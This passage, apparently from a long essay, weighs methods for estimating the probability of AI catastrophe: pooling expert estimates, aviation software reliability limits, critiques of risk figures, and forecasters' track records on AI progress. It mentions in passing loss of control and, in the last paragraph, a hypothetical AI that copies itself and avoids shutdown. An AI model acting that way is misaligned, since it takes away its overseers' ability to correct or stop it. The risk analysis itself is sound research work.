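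Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that regulators demand so much of nuclear studies that researchers have to treat uncertainty thoroughly even when they don't follow the SSHAC guidelines, and that some of them borrow parts of the SSHAC procedure. The two groups of studies may therefore have used similar methods. Their sites and dates also differed, and there were too few studies at most levels for a firm comparison. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, a preliminary study had a standard deviation of about 0.2 for one type of shaking, and the later level 4 study had about 0.5. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas think the more thorough treatment of uncertainty probably explains the increase.

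Their survey measures the width of the ranges, not their accuracy, so it can't show whether SSHAC studies are better calibrated. The survey gives little reason to expect that a more elaborate procedure would by itself correct overconfidence about AI. Such a procedure might still make different organisers' results more consistent, and the written justifications would let outsiders see which assumptions the results depend on.

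### Experts who hold different models

Combining experts' estimates can produce an answer that none of them believes. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world were 2045 and 2450, which average about 2248. A government that prepared for that year would be off by about two centuries according to either group.

In a paper on climate research, *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, the physicist David Keith (1996) warned against routinely pooling the judgements of experts who disagree about how the climate works. The share of experts who hold a theory is not the probability that the theory is true, so pooling by headcount can give a false impression of what is known. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that large differences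 between experts may reflect different schools of thought. It recommends working out what each judgement implies for the decision instead of combining them.

This is good advice as a first step, and sometimes it is enough. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.005 percent. All five people in the example would then support it, so there is no reason to pool their estimates. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that two models of AI risk can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the possible precautions in the same order. The ASSURANCE teams' frequencies showed much the same pattern.

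But if the precaution is worthwhile only when the probability is above 10 percent, two of the five people would support it and three would not. Somebody still has to decide, and either choice gives some views more weight than others. The linear pool is above 10 percent, which favors the precaution, while the median and the logarithmic pool are below it. A defender of pooling can accept that the pooled figure is nobody's forecast, since its purpose is to guide a decision-maker who doesn't know which expert is right. Keith's objection is a strong reason to publish the separate estimates next to the pooled one, but a decision-maker still has to weigh them.

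### Who joins the pool

A pooled estimate also depends on who is in the pool. If a sixth person joins the five and answers 95 percent, the linear pool rises from 24.7 to 36 percent and the logarithmic pool from 3.7 to 9.7 percent. If the sixth person instead answers 0.01 percent, the linear pool falls to 21 percent and the logarithmic pool to 1.4 percent. Anyone who can recruit a few like-minded people can therefore change the result without offering new evidence.

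Organisers can make it harder to pack the panel by fixing the entry rules before they see any answers. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive research contributions, and screened people at the start of the survey. But somebody still has to choose the rules, and admitting only AI experts to the XPT would have given a much higher estimate of extinction risk than admitting only superforecasters. Entry rules also can't correct for the reasons people enter the field.

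The SSHAC committee's treatment of outliers is another way to stop one extra recruit from changing the result. Suppose surveys showed that only 5 percent of informed people hold views like those of the person at 95 percent. If that person gets 5 percent of the weight and the other four share the rest equally, the linear pool is 11.5 percent and the logarithmic pool is 1.2 percent. This approach assumes that people can agree on who counts as informed. It also relies on the share of people who hold a view, which Keith's argument gives reason to distrust.

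Test questions can identify some unreliable members. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tried Cooke's method on groups of language models. Equal averaging worked well when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones joined, and the test questions identified the unreliable models. However, the models were answering questions with known answers, so the researchers could check which weighting worked best.

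A pool on AI risk could also include language models. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe considered using them as simulated experts, because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk. An organiser can add any number of simulated experts, which makes an open pool's estimate even easier to shift. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using AI systems to estimate the risk from systems of the same kind is circular.

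### Test questions for AI

Cooke's method works best when the test questions closely resemble the question that matters. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them about future ones. AI catastrophe has no past cases to ask about. Rowe and Beard consider the method poorly suited to existential risk for this reason. They note that nobody has a clear way to tell how accuracy over short periods relates to accuracy over long ones, and that the two may not be positively correlated.

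The choice of test questions could determine the result. If the test split all the weight equally between the people at 0.4 and 3 percent, the linear pool would be 1.7 percent, whereas an equal split between those at 25 and 95 percent would make it 60 percent. Questions about how fast AI systems improve might favour different people from questions about wars, epidemics or how well governments respond to new dangers. All of these subjects bear on the risk, and forecasters have not agreed on how to balance them.

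Researchers who build numerical models of AI risk already use a weaker version of the idea. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes giving experts simple calibration exercises, having superforecasters question the experts' reasoning, and asking each expert for a range around every estimate.

Testing experts on questions about next year's AI systems could reveal who gives ranges that are too narrow, even if no test can show who is right about catastrophe. If an expert's 90 percent ranges contain only half of the answers, that expert is overconfident in the same way the engineers were, and on a subject close to AI catastrophe. It would be reasonable to trust that expert's stated confidence less, though the test would not show whether their estimate of catastrophe is too high or too low.

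## The case against comparing a single estimate with a limit

Widened ranges and pooled estimates still give a regulator a number to compare with a tolerance limit. Some engineers have argued that this comparison is impossible for very strict limits, because nobody could gather enough evidence to show which side of the limit a system is on. They developed the argument for software that helps fly airliners, where the usual limit is about one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁻⁹) flight hours.

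### A billion hours without a failure

Software faults are present from the first day rather than developing through wear, and each input either triggers one or doesn't. But the inputs during a flight vary unpredictably, so failures come at irregular times and have an average rate, as the bursts of ammonia tanks do. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long engineers would have to test a program to observe such a rate. They took as the limit a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with ten thousand. A single failure would still leave the rate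 very uncertain.

An engineer could instead count the hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much confidence this gives somebody who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, her probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the chance that the program lasts as long again is one half. For an even chance of a billion more hours, she must already have watched it run for a billion hours, which is again about 114,000 years. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, by the 3/T rule that applied to the tanks, she would need three billion hours.

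A tester could test a program for less time if she had strong reasons to trust it beforehand, but Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons too weak. Suppose a company's method has produced ultra-reliable software in all of its n past projects, and she knows nothing else about it. The chance that the next project will also produce ultra-reliable software is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92 percent after ten successes. A mathematical proof that the program is correct may contain a mistake. Even a sound proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may leave something out.

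Extrapolating from earlier repairs does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation limit after 23 repairs. But the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each remaining one takes longer to find, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

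Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in a hundred hours. Rasmussen's team faced the same problem with the control rods, where their estimate depended almost entirely on whether failures were independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. With better programs, testing would probably not reveal the problem. If versions fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for a hundred years and still have a better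 than 90 percent chance of never seeing a joint failure.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checks its answers were correct. They thought their basic conclusion still held, but rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect.

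The argument applies to claims that a risk is below a strict limit. Showing that a risk is above the limit can be much easier. A program that meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours has only a one in a million chance of failing in its first thousand hours, so a failure in that time would be strong evidence that the program doesn't meet the limit. The difficulty of testing is therefore a reason to doubt reassuring figures but not, by itself, alarming ones.

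### What aviation requires in place of the test

Airliners with extensive software fly every day, so regulators must accept some other evidence. The American requirements appear in *AC 25.1309-1B*, a 2024 circular from the Federal Aviation Administration. Manufacturers should show that each catastrophic failure condition has an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. They must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

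Aircraft designers have to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". A manufacturer therefore usually can't justify leaving out a backup by calculating that the part is extremely reliable. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for example when it accepts that a failure is so physically implausible that it will never happen. Otherwise, designers combine precautions such as duplicate systems, physical separation, warnings to the crew and safety margins.

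The FAA introduced numerical probabilities in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement. Under the current circular, a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the analysis is too uncertain. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors. It asks manufacturers to check with pilots, engineers and other specialists that people will notice a warning and have time to act on it.

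For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned series of checks on the requirements, the design and the finished product. The main standard for software is DO-178C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the standard's levels depend on the worst effect that faulty software could have on the aircraft. The levels range from A, which has the most rigorous objectives, to E, which has none.

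An earlier version of the standard set no error probabilities because existing methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the level needed. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators still demanded an extremely low failure rate, then accepted evidence of good practice that could not show that the rate had been met. In 2011 they added that the industry had collected little data on how well the recommended practices worked.

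Guidelines in the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower risk, its designers had to add a separate safety system. Because of this rule, they did not have to prove an extremely low failure rate for the software, but they still had to show that the two systems wouldn't fail together.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI

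Aviation regulators at least have a product to inspect and a history of similar products. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable. They accept forecasting as an academic activity and think it may help companies, but they object to governments basing policy on the forecasts.

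Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who publishes odds for a horse race, a government that restricts the release of AI models because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to the people the restriction burdens. They think a forecaster can try to justify a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement.

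Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk well from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by only 20 percent. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

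A good theory can make up for missing cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. The calculation works because an asteroid impact is purely physical. Some researchers have tried to predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how many computations a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this method far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the method does not address loss of control.

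Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining basis for an estimate, personal judgement, "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models and much speculation, for example about whether an AI would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Correcting for errors in the argument, as Ord and colleagues recommend, doesn't remove the guesswork, because the probability that a model is wrong can't be calculated from the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject using forecasters' past accuracy to decide whom to trust.

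They conclude that governments have no justified probability on which to base restrictions on AI development. The figure matters because, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

Their claim about past cases is a matter of degree, as they acknowledge. Engineers also use data from cases that only partly fit. For example, Feynman's estimate from the record of unmanned rockets was far closer to the Shuttle's actual loss rate than the managers' estimate of one in 100,000. But unmanned rockets resemble the Shuttle far more closely than extinct animals resemble a society that has built superintelligent AI.

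### Two replies

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who avoid probabilities still make predictions, but less clearly. She pointed out that "negligible" is also an estimate of a risk, and that people interpret such words very differently. A stated probability lets others see when a forecaster has changed their mind. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, though some newspapers had been predicting that it would not.

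Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another person who puts it at 10 percent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The other person, who had given it an 80 percent chance, raises theirs only to 10.2 percent.

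The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, makes the total risk at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original estimate. If the sceptic's other figures are right, the estimate after an attack can be at most one in 10,000. Hickman seems to have overlooked this, but the mistake supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "very unlikely".

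Consistency is a weaker test than the one the Ukraine forecasters faced, since a person can have perfectly consistent beliefs and still be wrong by orders of magnitude. Hickman's reply also does not provide the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, but it does show that governments can't avoid the problem by refusing to use numbers. An official who decides that AI needs no special restrictions is still relying on an estimate, and leaving it unstated makes it harder to criticise.

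The other reply is that uncertainty also undermines confident inaction. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they can say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions.

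Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify the restriction, while people who oppose it do not have to prove that the risk is low. This may be enough to defend the view that nobody has yet made the case for restrictions. But their further claim, that restrictions would probably increase the risk, is a prediction about AI catastrophe and needs the same kind of evidence that they demand of forecasters.

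### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers alongside it that do, called belief and plausibility. Both come from a theory of evidence that the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

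Lohn illustrates belief and plausibility with a die of which someone has seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Only one side certainly has a star, so the belief that the next throw will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. A reasonable probability is 1/3, because one of the three sides seen has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the unseen sides. If that person had seen all six, belief, plausibility and probability would be the same.

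For AI, an expert would divide 100 percent between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Lohn calculates the expert's probability as the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against. Two people with very different probabilities could therefore assign the same percentage to evidence for catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started at about 0.1 percent and the concerned group at 25 percent, but both groups could have assigned 0.05 percent to evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics would then have assigned 49.95 percent to evidence against it and 50 percent to ignorance, and the concerned group 0.15 percent and 99.8 percent. Nobody asked the groups to divide their estimates this way, so this is only an arithmetical possibility.

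Under Lohn's formula, somebody with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would have a probability of 100 percent, however great their ignorance. The formula's conversion to a single probability is therefore unreliable when the evidence on one side is close to zero, though belief and plausibility do not depend on the conversion.

Lohn then combines two experts who give 15 and 20 percent. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent are ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so its plausibility is 1. The combined belief is the chance that at least one of the two has reliable evidence:

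1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

If the remainders are instead evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

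Lohn also works out a case in which an analyst considers each expert only 30 percent reliable and treats the other 70 percent as ignorance. The table compares the results.

| How the analyst treats the experts' answers | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Remainder is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
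| Remainder is evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Remainder is evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Suppose a regulator has set a limit of 10 percent. Belief and plausibility are both above the limit in the first row and both below it in the second, while in the other three rows the limit lies between them. Because the experts gave the same two numbers in all five rows, a regulator who knows only those numbers can't tell which row applies. Lohn's additional questions would help narrow it down.

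The figure of 0.042 is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule treats both estimates as independent evidence that a catastrophe is less likely than not. In effect, it assumes that an expert without evidence would say 50 percent. If both experts had started from 1 percent and separately found evidence that raised their estimates to 15 and 20 percent, the ordinary rules of probability would give a combined estimate of about 81 percent. So to combine the estimates, an analyst also has to know what probability each expert started from.

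Lohn admits that the rules can give very different and sometimes paradoxical results. Suppose one expert gives 99 percent to a catastrophe from misuse, another gives 99 percent to a catastrophe from loss of control, and each gives 1 percent to no catastrophe. If the two catastrophes can't both happen, the only outcome both experts consider possible is no catastrophe, so Dempster's rule gives it a probability of 100 percent. Both rules also require independent experts. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a version of the logarithmic pool.

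Lohn also admits that belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something unknowable, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as they are of probabilities. Experts have had less practice with them, so their answers may be less accurate. His main aim is to make people's uncertainty easier to understand, and he accepts that probability may turn out to be the better tool. His proposal meets part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation, since an expert would have to state how strong the evidence is on each side, but it doesn't supply any new evidence.

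### Meaningless, too imprecise or unfit to justify coercion

Critics of AI risk estimates may be claiming that the numbers are meaningless, that they are too imprecise to compare with a limit, or that they can't justify coercive policies. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one without the others.

The engineering record does not support the claim that a probability is meaningless if nobody can verify it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That is a clear and reasonable requirement, even though no test before the first flight could show that a program meets it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini defended probabilities against engineers who wanted to stop using them for software faults. They wrote that if the calculation shows few grounds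 for confidence, this is "a benefit, not a defect". AI catastrophe has no fleet and no long-run frequency, so its probability has to express a degree of belief, as with the covered die. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves largely agree that people may assign probabilities to unique events.

The record supports the claim that such estimates are often too imprecise for a threshold test. Butler and Finelli showed that evidence from feasible tests falls short of the strictest limits by several orders of magnitude, and the FAA will not generally accept a calculation alone. Estimates of AI catastrophe have even less evidence behind them. But imprecision matters only when the range of uncertainty includes the limit. The ASSURANCE teams' results differed by a factor of a hundred, yet every team that calculated societal risk put the site above the Dutch limit. If the limit were a 1 percent chance of extinction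 from AI by 2100, the XPT's median expert estimate would be above it and the median superforecaster estimate below it, so a verdict based on one group's estimate would depend on which group the regulator asked. Some decision rules can use such estimates without relying on a single one.

Whether an uncertain estimate can justify coercion is mainly a political question. Aviation regulators routinely use coercion, since a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until it has shown that the design is safe enough. They put the burden of proof on whoever introduces the hazard, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants a restriction. Regulators also impose rules that don't depend on a probability, such as the ban on designs in which one failure can cause a catastrophe. A government could restrict AI on similar grounds, so some restrictions might be justified even if the probabilities are unreliable.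 But halting the development of a whole technology is a much larger imposition than a rule for certifying one aircraft design, and a society could reasonably ask for stronger evidence first.

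## Whether past accuracy shows whose estimate to trust

A regulator who gets one verdict from the median expert and another from the median superforecaster might reasonably ask which group has been right more often. Weighting experts by skill requires evidence that some are more skilled than others, and the right amount to widen a range depends on how far earlier forecasts missed. Without evidence about past accuracy, a regulator has less reason to trust either correction, and the case against comparing an estimate with a limit is stronger.

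Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100, so all the evidence about accuracy comes from other questions.

### The first results of the XPT

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions could distinguish skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

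Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if any estimates of extinction risk deserved some trust, the superforecasters' did, because earlier research had found forecasting specialists more accurate than subject experts. The XPT results so far do not support that preference.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. This supports pooling forecasts even when nobody can tell which forecasters are the most skilled. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score well on such questions until one of the events happens, so its score is weak evidence of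 how likely a catastrophe is.

The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
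| Gold-level performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters' in every row. This is weak evidence in the experts' favour, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, and so together they provide little more evidence than one question would. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

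The results for climate technology also make the experts' advantage on AI less impressive. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which would have produced the same pattern.

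The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy and views on risk may still be related, because luck strongly affects a score based on 38 questions and would tend to hide a real relationship. For now, there is no good reason to expect that weighting the XPT's participants by their scores would give a more accurate estimate of extinction risk.

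### Newer forecasts of AI progress

AI Digest surveyed 421 people about what the state of AI would be at the end of 2025. Unlike the XPT results, the survey results include ranges around individual forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers with what happened. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and three quarters of all respondents thought human-level AI had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to something as bad as extinction.

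The forecasters' median predictions were good on several benchmarks. They expected AI to solve 40 percent of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, and it solved 40.7 percent. They underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity benchmark (they predicted 62 percent and it scored 82) and overestimated it on a programming one (they predicted 88 percent and it scored 80.9). They did worse outside the benchmarks. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly double the median forecast of $16 billion. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem was about a third of what they had predicted.

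Respondents could add an 80 percent range to each forecast. Across the seven questions with ranges, 77 percent of the 906 ranges contained the true value, close to the 80 percent expected. The share was 58 percent on the revenue question and 87 percent on the programming benchmark. The seven embankment specialists did far worse, as none of their 50 percent ranges contained the true value.

These figures give the size of the correction that the widening argument requires. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain the truth 77 percent of the time have to be about 6 percent wider to contain it 80 percent of the time, and ranges that contain it 58 percent of the time have to be 60 percent wider. The right correction therefore depends heavily on which questions the forecasters face. The 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so they are much less informative than 906 separate tests would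 be. Fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been unusually careful. All the forecasts looked only about a year ahead.

The people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

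Results from LEAP, the institute's repeated survey, show more underestimates. In the fourth round, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the round closed. That was about five years earlier than forecast, though a reader noted that it meant solving only five of 15 problems.

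In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model before the round closed.

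In the same round, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. Using the 2022 results to correct the two groups' 2026 forecasts would have shifted the superforecasters' forecasts towards faster progress by more than the experts', even though the superforecasters already expected faster progress. Engineers face this problem less often, because publishing a pump's failure rate does not change it.

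Forecasts about mathematics were further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is about 6 percent a year at a constant rate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one that year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, that September.

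*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about 18 months of forecasts. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts also underestimated it, and that the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd chose the forecasts and graded many of them informally, so this ranking is less reliable than the XPT's scores. But some people did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent.

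### What a scoring rule can detect

All these results concern events that forecasters thought fairly likely, or at least possible, within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record of this kind, however long, can show whether someone greatly overestimates the probability of rare events.

Their argument uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Certainty about the right answer scores zero, and lower probabilities give increasingly negative scores. Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so when the true probability is one in a million, G overestimates it 10,000-fold. Each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for F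 to have a 95 percent chance of a better average score than G. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, each would have to answer about a trillion.

The number is so large because F and G differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions G scores 0.0025 worse than F on average, so the average gap over all questions is 0.000025. Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.5, which is 20,000 times the gap. Averaging over N questions divides the effect of luck by the square root of N, so N must be 20,000², or 400 million, just to make that effect as small as the gap.

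But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions, so nearly all the luck comes from questions on which the two would have agreed. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If the organisers use only questions with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 are enough.

G's overestimate is even easier to detect when the true probability is far below 1 percent. If G gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events and is right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of them happens. This is the 3/T rule that engineers can use for tanks and software. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". Somebody who collected several hundred suitable rare-event questions could detect it, although an ordinary record of mixed questions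 would not be enough.

The calculation also doesn't cover a forecaster who says 30 percent when the truth is 1 percent. Suppose she gives 30 percent to each of nine independent events and none of them happens. The chance of that is 4 percent if her estimates are right and 91 percent if the true probability is 1 percent, so nine questions can provide strong evidence against her. Many of the most controversial estimates of AI catastrophe are in this range, but it is hard to find nine events comparable to an AI catastrophe. A forecaster could be right about elections, epidemics and benchmarks and wrong only about catastrophe, and no number of ordinary questions would expose the error. The same is true of a forecaster who says one in a million.

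Underestimates are easier to detect when the event happens, since a forecaster who gave it a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives uncertain forecasters a reason to report the higher end of their range. But a forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the mean of the range. For a small, very uncertain risk, the mean can be far above the median, but reporting it is not exaggerating, because it is the number a decision-maker needs, as in the game with two coins. In the case of human extinction, forecasters would never be penalized for an underestimate, because no one would be left to score them.

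### How engineers build up a record

Engineers can't wait for hundreds of core melts either, but they can check parts of the calculation. In the earlier broken-pipe example, the emergency cooling is assumed to fail once in every hundred times it is needed. If a hundred reactors each test their cooling once a month, operators should see about 12 failures a year. If they see 120, the estimate for that path is about ten times too low, and they have learned this within a year and without an accident.

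Near misses and the records of similar machines can also be used to check an estimate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff used a failed test to make their own estimate for the emergency shutdown system, and Feynman compared the Shuttle with unmanned rockets.

These data help because the tested part is the one that would have to work in an accident, and the fault tree specifies how its failure rate affects the total. But they leave out whatever nobody tests, and tests of single components can't show how often several will fail together.

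### Which AI events could serve as tests

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that too few forecasts about advanced AI have resolved to check forecasters' calibration. They propose signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasts of such events would build up a track record, but it would mostly show how well forecasters predict AI capabilities.

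Other events are closer to the harm. In the ninth round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about smaller disasters caused by AI, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The adversarial collaboration suggested another event, a finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Together, these events bear on three of the four points on which the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed: AI systems' goals, how much damage they can do, and how society responds.

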